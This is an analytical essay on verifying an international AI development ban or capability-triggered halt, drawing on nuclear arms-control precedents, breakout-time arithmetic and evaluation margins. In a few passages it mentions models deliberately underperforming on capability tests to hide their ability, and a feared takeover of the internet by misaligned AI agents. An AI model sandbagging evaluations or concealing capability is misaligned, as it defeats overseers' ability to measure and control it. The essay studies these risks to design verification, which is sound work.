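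Waiting for a pattern of violations is also risky, as the end of the INF Treaty showed. The United States began raising concerns about a Russian missile in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The treaty's commission discussed the dispute in November 2016 without progress, and Russia went on to deploy several battalions with the missile. A HuffPost opinion article, *The INF Treaty and Russia's Challenge to U.S. Security*, defended the mild American response, arguing that the missile did not shift the military balance much and that Washington had detected it early. By Nitze's standard, verification had succeeded, yet the treaty collapsed in 2019. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) conclude that states should raise such concerns early and, where possible,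 in confidence, before public accusations become fixed policy.

### Who decides

Inspectors collect evidence but rarely make the final judgement on what it means. Under the INF Treaty, national political leaders made the final judgement on compliance, according to the Federation of American Scientists. SIPRI notes that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations were satisfied with Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements on long-range weapons, while the Reagan administration rejected those agreements based on the same evidence.

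Applying a numerical limit still takes judgement. Scher and colleagues argue that such limits prevent disputes over wording, and cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But American scientists had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from vibrations in the ground, and the rock at the Soviet site carried vibrations differently from the rock in Nevada. In 1987 six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site supported a different correction for the rock. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, believes that politics influenced the original charge.

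A FLOP limit could lead to the same kind of argument. Inspectors might learn how many chips a hidden site had and how long they ran, but not how efficiently. If inspectors knew only that the chips ran at between 25 and 50 per cent of their peak, their estimate of the run's size could be wrong by a factor of two, enough to put a run on either side of the limit.

Under the MIRI draft, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council then decides whether there was a violation, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, just as they can veto an inspection. The draft also lets a state act alone on "credible evidence", by imposing sanctions or, as a last resort, attacking data centres. In practice, the two powers would judge each other, and each would need a clear standard of proof. American officials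 already classify violations as "possible", "probable" or established, depending on their confidence in the data. A treaty could require only questions after a possible violation, require an inspection after a probable one, and reserve penalties for established ones.

Evidence of hidden chips is easier to share, because both governments can send people to count them. To show that a hidden model was dangerous, the accuser needs the model, which the accused state has. If that state refuses to hand it over, the other parties must judge the violation by the size of the training run, as they would under a ban.

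## How much warning does each structure give?

Evidence of cheating is useful only if it arrives while the other parties can still act on it. Nuclear arms controllers describe the time available as breakout time, which runs from the start of cheating to the forbidden result. Detection time starts at the same moment and ends when the other parties know about the cheating. After that they need time to respond. An agreement gives enough warning if

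detection time + response time < breakout time

If the left side is larger, the violator finishes first, however good the evidence turns out to be.

The International Atomic Energy Agency applies this rule through timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon its inspectors should detect a diversion of nuclear material. The goals are shortest for material that a state could quickly make into a bomb, such as separated plutonium, and longer for material that needs reprocessing or further enrichment first.

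### Iran's twelve months

Breakout time became a public measure of success in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. It was the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, roughly 25 kilograms. The Arms Control Association's *Section 3*, part of a guide to the deal, puts breakout time at two to three months under the interim restrictions of 2013 and twelve months under the final agreement. Negotiators lengthened it by limiting Iran's enrichment capacity, enrichment level and uranium stockpile.

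In January 2019, American intelligence agencies still put Iran's breakout time at about a year. By December 2020, after the United States had left the nuclear deal and Iran had exceeded its limits, the estimate had fallen to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021).

The twelve months covered only producing the uranium. Iran would have needed more time to build a weapon, so the real warning was longer. JINSA, an American advocacy group, argued that the less a deal reversed Iran's programme, the stricter the measures for detecting a breakout would have to be. It applied the same reasoning to "sneakout", in which a state uses secret plants instead of its declared ones.

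Negotiators limited Iran's enrichment capacity and its stockpile of partly enriched uranium. The rough counterparts in AI are chips and the weights of existing models. The MIRI draft would leave most chips running and let people keep the weights, so by JINSA's reasoning inspectors would have to be quick.

### How long a forbidden run takes

For a ban based on training compute, breakout time follows from the formula for a run's total FLOP:

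breakout time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

The table assumes 10^15 operations a second for each H100, and chips running at half their peak speed (50 per cent utilisation).

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 230 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 230 days |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |

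A state with 10,000 hidden chips could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days, less than the five days the draft gives an accused state to explain itself. One run of that size probably wouldn't defeat the treaty's purpose, so the 10^25 column is a better guide to how much warning there would be before a serious violation.

The same formula gives the size of the smallest hidden cluster that inspectors must be able to find. If detection takes 60 days and the response another 30, a violator can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP within those 90 days with about 260 chips, a run of 10^25 with 2,600, and a run of 10^26 with 26,000. Intelligence services could probably find a site of 10,000 chips but perhaps not one of 1,000. A ban with a limit of 10^26 FLOP therefore gives enough warning, a limit of 10^25 may not, and a limit of 10^24 does not.

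Like the Iranian figure, these times are incomplete, because they exclude the time a violator needs to prepare data, run experiments and recover from failed attempts. That would add little for a team repeating a known recipe, but might add much more for a team trying something new.

### Gathering chips, or using those already installed

The formula assumes that the chips are already in place. Suppose instead that a violator diverts 50 chips a month and trains on them as they arrive. Its total computation would grow with the square of the time elapsed, passing 10^24 FLOP after about five and a half months, with roughly 275 chips, and 10^25 after about 17 months, with 870. Inspectors who couldn't detect the training would still have over a year to notice the missing chips before the run reached 10^25 FLOP. Watching for diverted chips therefore gives much more warning than looking for the run.

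A state that breaks the agreement openly can use chips it already has. Under the MIRI draft, a government could order a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s to switch from inference to training, and the site would reach 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. Inspectors would notice at once, leaving nearly all of that time to respond, but this is far less than the year that the Iran deal provided.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would instead keep the chips so people can go on using today's AI, and rely on strong verification and political will to stop a violator in time.

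An open breakout would take longer under some technical limits than others. Scher and Thiergart point out that their proposed limits on the connections between chips depend on networking equipment, so a state could easily undo them if its domestic priorities changed. An agreement meant to last decades would need something more permanent. Chips that can't train models would be harder to get around, because the violator would have to replace them.

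Equal limits also don't give equal warning. According to *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China but is only a few months ahead in research. If both countries left an agreement on the same day and used all their chips, the United States would reach any given FLOP total in a ninth of the time. China would therefore have more reason to demand that American chips be slow to convert.

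### Models that already exist

Stored weights shorten breakout time further. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a dangerous model from scratch takes 10^26 FLOP, but giving an existing frontier model another 10^24 FLOP of training would produce the same ability. With 10,000 chips, starting from the existing model cuts breakout time from 230 days to about two. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training addresses this, but a single unmonitored cluster of 16 chips running at half speed could reach that limit in about five months.

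Inspectors can't remove this head start by ordering companies to delete their models. *The Closing Window* explains that ordinary training places many copies of a model on different chips and saves many checkpoints. A developer could also extract weights from its own secure hardware far more easily than a thief could. The other parties should therefore assume that a violator still has the best model it owned when the agreement began.

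How close a ban leaves the world to danger thus depends on how capable the best models were when it took effect. A frontier company keeps the capabilities it already has under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues therefore want a ban to start before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, its owner needs only enough chips to run it, and breakout time falls to almost nothing.

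Nobody can say exactly when that point will come. *The Closing Window* notes that developers don't know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and recommends acting early. This uncertainty is a good argument for an early ban, but it also means that nobody can say how many months of warning the ban would provide.

### Fifty-one days under a triggered halt

Under a capability-triggered halt, the important delay is the time between a model crossing the capability threshold and its training stopping. Suppose evaluators test each frontier model every 30 days, a test takes 14 days, and the decision and shutdown take another seven. A model that crosses the threshold just after one test begins can improve for 51 days before training stops. If crossings fall at random between tests, the average delay is 36 days.

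The trigger therefore needs a safety margin at least as large as the amount a model can improve during the delay. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can answer an average of 120 questions on the earlier 200-question test. If models gain five questions a month, they gain 8.5 in 51 days. A model that averages 111.5 on the day of a test could become dangerous before the next test leads to a halt, so evaluators need to catch it on that day's test.

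The margin also has to be wider because scores vary by chance. A model that averages 111.5 will score below 100 about one time in twenty, so evaluators have to set the trigger at 100 instead of 120 to catch it 95 per cent of the time.

The trigger also depends on how fast AI is improving, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Amodei described an acceleration in September but gave no rate. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, with 1.3 and 3 times also plausible, but its estimate for all developers together was 1.4 times, so progress may be steadier.

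The table applies these estimates to the example, assuming a steady rate of five questions a month. The last column uses a 25-day test, the time OpenAI needed for Astra.

| Speed of progress | Questions gained in 51 days | Trigger with a 14-day test | Trigger with a 25-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8.5 | 100 | 98 |
| 1.3 times as fast | 11 | 97 | 95 |
| Twice as fast | 17 | 91 | 88 |
| Three times as fast | 25.5 | 83 | 77 |

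A lower trigger stops more harmless models. With the trigger at 100 and steady progress, a model that averages 95 would set off a halt about one time in four, even though it would still be five months away from the danger level.

It may also be wrong to assume steady monthly gains. Gan models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in every field. Progress in the model accelerates because more capable AI makes research more productive, and the second half of the capability index takes about three months. By his equations, AI advances by about 2 per cent of the index during a 51-day delay at the start of the period and about 36 per cent during one at the end. The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement, but any similar acceleration would make a fixed margin too small when it mattered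 most.

A treaty could slow progress instead of lowering the trigger, for instance by making developers wait before they use a new model for research. The effect would be modest, because research would continue during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the year or two he had hoped pacing might gain. A delay of 37 or 126 days would be spread over the whole path to superintelligence, so it would slow progress in any one 51-day period only a little.

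### A second margin for cheating after the halt

The 51-day margin only ensures that training stops before the model becomes dangerous. In the worst case the model is then almost at the danger level, and a company that secretly continued would need hardly any time to reach it. To leave time for catching such a company, the trigger needs a second margin:

total margin = monthly gain × (months from crossing to shutdown + violator's relative speed × months to detect and respond)

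Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used, so a violator with a quarter of the frontier's compute works at half its speed. If detection and response take 90 days, the violator makes 45 days' worth of frontier progress. The margin has to cover those 45 days plus the first 51, a total of 96 days, or 16 questions at the steady rate. After allowing for luck, the trigger falls from 100 to about 92, or to about 76 if progress is twice as fast.

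### Warning shrinks during a pause

Whether a ban or a trigger stops development, the warning it gives can shrink over time because companies keep buying chips. In Gan's model, one country is six months behind the other when both pause. If the country that is behind secretly continues, it needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer are left to pick up as the gap closes.

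A secret programme that starts a year into the pause has more chips than one that starts at the beginning, and catches up in 8.6 months. One that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be in time at the beginning of the pause but too late for a programme that began in month 12. A treaty therefore needs detection goals that get shorter every year.

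The window would also be shorter between more equal rivals. A country six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader, so the United States' lead in chips gives it extra warning. Gan's estimate of the window may shrink too quickly, though, because he assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, while chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year.

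Gan also estimates how good detection must be to make cheating unattractive. Under his assumptions about national costs and benefits, a 32 per cent chance of detection within the first 12-month window is enough. Inspectors would then take 31 months on average to find a violation, and a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would require an average detection time of about five months at the start of the pause, and two and a half months after two years. The stricter standard seems right if cheating could lead to a catastrophe.

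Better monitoring costs more. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive for both countries to accept after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If a country needs two months to restart its own development after an alarm, this happens after 10.9 months instead. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and strategic control, so the dates are illustrations, but they show that a two-month response time can shorten an agreement by eight months.

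Countries outside the agreement also limit how much warning it gives. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### Does a ban give more warning?

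The main argument for a ban is that it stops everyone further from the danger level. In the 200-question example, suppose the best models average 60 when the ban takes effect. At five questions a month, they would need 12 months at full speed to reach the danger level of 120. A hidden programme with a quarter of the frontier's compute would need two years, and one with a hundredth would need ten. Under a halt with both margins, the programme with a quarter of the compute could reach the danger level in 90 days.

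Those long times apply only if the violator has to do the research itself. If it already has a recipe, it needs only the time for the training run, which is 230 days for 10^25 FLOP on 1,000 chips. If the ban takes effect when the best models already average 110, the quarter-sized programme is only four months from the danger level. A late ban may therefore give little more warning than a halt.

In September, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a misaligned group of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. As of December, three to nine months of that period remain. This is one executive's guess about one danger, but it suggests that a ban signed now might have less than a year before the danger arrives.

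Defenders of a halt can also point out that its inspectors examine frontier models directly. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors track companies' internal models with a capability index that includes some private tests. If a developer trained its model to score badly, auditors could train it further on research tasks to bring out its real ability. Weekly tests would cut the worst-case delay from 51 days to 28. Under a ban based only on compute, inspectors would not examine models, and counting chips would give no warning of a dangerous model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP.

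Direct access helps only with models that inspectors know about. The 2025 AI Frontiers essay *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside staff in laboratories and data centres would make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for the sites where they work, but it doesn't speed up detection at an undeclared site, and a ban could also place inspectors in the same buildings.

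A halt could match the two years of warning in the example only if drafters set its trigger much lower. The margin would have to cover 12 months of frontier progress plus the 51-day delay, so the trigger would be about 41 of 200 questions. The best models in the example already average 60, so the halt would begin on the day the treaty took effect.

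## Were total bans easier to check than limits in past arms treaties?

Arms controllers also argue that violations of a total ban are easier to prove, regardless of how much warning the ban gives. One sighting of a banned weapon is enough to prove a violation, whereas under a limit, an inspector who sees a weapon still has to work out whether the other side has too many.

Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, wrote in recollections published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japanese and Chinese diplomats pressed the Soviet Union to give up its intermediate-range missiles everywhere during the missile talks of the 1980s. The diplomats did not mention that Soviet missiles left in Asia could be aimed at their own countries. Instead, they warned that any other deal would run into trouble over verification in Washington, since "zero was easier to verify than some finite number".

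Nitze made a similar point in a December 1987 speech, which appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He said a planned treaty on long-range weapons needed wider inspections than the INF Treaty because it would limit weapons instead of banning them. The treaty, START I, allowed each side 6,000 warheads. According to Mayhew and colleagues, its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages and covered topics including counting rules and the monitoring of missile factories.

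But some limits were easy to check. The 1972 SALT I agreement stopped the construction of new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. Each side checked the other with satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors. Missile silos are large and don't move. Nuclear testing is a better comparison because governments have negotiated both a limit and a ban on it.

### Measuring 150 kilotons

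American officials at first thought a limit on nuclear tests would be easier to verify than a complete ban. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* says the Eisenhower administration, facing claims that nobody could verify a complete ban, proposed in 1960 to forbid only the tests that monitors could detect. Later talks on a complete ban failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and continued testing underground.

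The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Foreign seismometers could easily detect an explosion that large, but checking compliance also required measuring its yield. Seismologists based their estimates mostly on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy, so Soviet tests looked too large until American officials corrected for the colder rock in Kazakhstan.

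Random error remained after the correction. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. Seismologists could reduce this factor to about 1.5 by combining three independent methods, and to about 1.3 by also calibrating the test site with explosions of known size. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the 150-kiloton limit, assuming errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

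| Uncertainty factor | True yield if the estimate is 150 kilotons | Estimate needed to put the whole range above 150 | Chance that a 200-kiloton test appears legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 to 300 | 300 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 100 to 225 | 225 | 8% |
| 1.3 | 115 to 195 | 195 | 2% |

A state that tested at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would appear to break it about half the time. By the late 1980s, roughly ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. When seismologists applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit.

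The Reagan administration rejected the treaty over verification, then began negotiating new rules in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. It wanted to measure every Soviet test above 50 kilotons on site, using a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable down a hole beside the bomb and calculate the yield from how quickly the shock wave crushes the cable. The Soviets argued that distant seismic instruments were accurate enough, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests* reported in March 1988.

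The two governments tried both approaches together in 1988, exploding one bomb in Nevada on 17 August and one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side measured both explosions with its own equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with the treaty's ratification in December 1990, sixteen years after its signature. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before ratification, and the United States stopped testing in 1992, so the measuring system was little used.

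### A ban on tests of every size

To prove a violation of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, monitors only have to show that a nuclear explosion took place, without measuring its yield. According to the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the treaty's seismic network has a 90 per cent chance of detecting explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world, if the tester does not muffle them.

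A tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which spreads the pressure over the walls. This can weaken low-frequency seismic waves by a factor of up to 70, but high-frequency waves by a factor of only about seven to ten. The full National Research Council study behind the academies' summary identifies only two other evasion methods worth serious discussion: hiding a test behind a mining explosion and testing below the detection level. In Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America, even a tester with a perfect cavity would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection under 10 per cent.

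That is less than a 150th of the yield the 1974 treaty allowed. So although monitoring can miss small tests, the ban restricts weapons designers far more than a perfectly verified 150-kiloton limit would.

Monitors also have to distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake or a quarry blast. The network's operators detect and locate events, but the National Research Council notes that the treaty leaves member states to decide what each event was. Governments can therefore still disagree under a ban, though about whether a test happened rather than how large it was.

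In 2026, American officials accuse China of secret nuclear tests, an allegation that Rombach and Wirth (2026), in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, treat as unconfirmed. *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in China Daily, presents China's 30-year testing moratorium as proof of its restraint. On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the blast imitated a muffled test, the kind China is alleged to have conducted. The 1996 test-ban treaty would allow on-site inspections, but it has never entered into force, so neither country can use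 them to settle the question.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty comes closest to supporting the negotiators' argument that total bans are easier to check than limits. It eliminated a whole class of missiles, 2,692 of them in three years, so any an inspector found afterwards would have been a violation.

Inspectors still needed to know how many missiles there had been. The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20 missiles. According to press clippings in the same CIA file, the CIA had estimated 700 and the Defense Intelligence Agency 1,000 to 1,200. Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide a few. But he argued that they could not test them, train crews or maintain bases without the United States noticing, so a hidden force would not stay militarily useful.

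A permitted missile made the ban on the SS-20 harder to check. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) explains that the SS-20's first stage was practically identical to that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and that one factory at Votkinsk made both. This came out only in the last weeks of the talks and could have wrecked them. The solution was to station about 30 American inspectors beside the factory, where they checked departing vehicles for thirteen years. The Soviets demanded equal treatment and got a similar post at a plant in Utah, although no comparable problem existed there.

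The INF Treaty covered only missiles above a minimum range of 500 kilometres, and the dispute that ended it was about whether Russia's 9M729 missile could fly farther than that. Washington said that it could, and Moscow said that it could not. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show the missile to American experts, who could judge its range partly from the size of its fuel tanks. The ban thus had the same kind of measurement problem as a limit for missiles near the 500-kilometre threshold.

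### Two bans with weaker checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no body to inspect them. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, but the outbreak did not prove one, because anthrax also occurs naturally and Soviet officials could plausibly blame contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would fail to catch cheating and would expose the secrets of American companies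 and biodefence laboratories.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger checks. Its inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile in 2023. But members have never used its challenge inspections, which the Soviet Union had accepted in principle by the time of Nitze's 1987 speech.

A total ban can make a violation obvious without settling who committed it, as happened in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared chemical weapons. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Sarin has no civilian use, so its discovery proved that somebody had broken the ban. International investigators blamed the Syrian government, which denied it, and Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

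Many other chemicals have lawful uses. Phosgene, used as a poison gas in the First World War, is also a raw material for plastics. The convention lets factories make it for peaceful purposes but requires plants that produce more than 30 tonnes a year to declare it. So even within a total ban, inspectors work with a quantity threshold and have to ask what the material is for.

### Capability scores and kilotons

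Like the 150-kiloton limit, a capability trigger allows an activity up to a measured level. A model whose true average is exactly 120 on the earlier 200-question test would cross a threshold of 120 about half the time, much as a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons would measure above the limit about half the time.

Random error is smaller in the AI example. In 95 cases out of 100, chance would move that model's score by up to about 14 questions, or 11 per cent, either way, whereas the best seismic estimates were uncertain by 30 per cent. The larger problem is systematic error, like that caused by the difference between rock in Nevada and Kazakhstan. OpenAI's adjustment for refusals alone raised Astra's score on laboratory questions by almost a third.

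Seismologists could correct for the rock because CORRTEX gave them a separate measurement of the same explosion. AI evaluators have nothing as good. The nearest equivalent is a trial that compares people working with and without the model, and evaluators could use its results to calibrate cheaper question sets. That calibration would soon expire, because the rock under a test site stays the same for decades, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

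A violator can also exploit some measurement errors more easily with AI than with nuclear tests. A state can't know in advance whether random seismic error will make its next test look smaller, so it gains little from that error. But a model that deliberately underperforms always lowers its score. Testing in an underground cavity similarly makes an explosion look smaller, but cavities are hard to build, and physics limits how much they can muffle. Nobody has established a similar limit on how much capability a model can conceal.

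The MIRI draft's FLOP limit is also a ceiling, so it could lead to disputes over measurement. But computation is a physical quantity, so the two governments could copy the 1988 experiments. Each could carry out a training run of known size while the other measured it with its own meters. That would calibrate power readings on both countries' chips before either government based an accusation on those readings.

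### Chips that stay in use

The claim that any sighting is a violation applies poorly to a ban on AI training. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a cluster of AI chips can train medical models as well as cyberweapons, so its presence doesn't reveal a breach. Inspectors at a data centre, much like the Americans at Votkinsk, would be watching a site that could produce both legal and illegal things. But the Americans were looking for a missile that left on a vehicle, whereas a newly trained model is a file that may never leave the building.

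The MIRI draft's rule that larger clusters must be in monitored facilities works more like a total ban. An inspector who found 1,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse would prove a violation without learning what the chips had computed. A capability-triggered halt could include the same rule, but then it would need a register of small clusters as well as large ones.

Nitze's reassurance about hidden missiles doesn't apply to AI. A secret missile force needed flight tests, trained crews and bases, all of which satellites might reveal. Training a model in secret takes electricity and cooling, but the finished model can run on sixteen chips and needs no test that an outsider could see. The Soviet biological programme, which used laboratories and fermenters much like those of a vaccine maker, is a closer precedent.

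Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The 1974 treaty suggests that building the instruments may take less time than getting governments to use them together. American scientists developed CORRTEX in the mid-1970s, but the two governments did not use it together until 1988.
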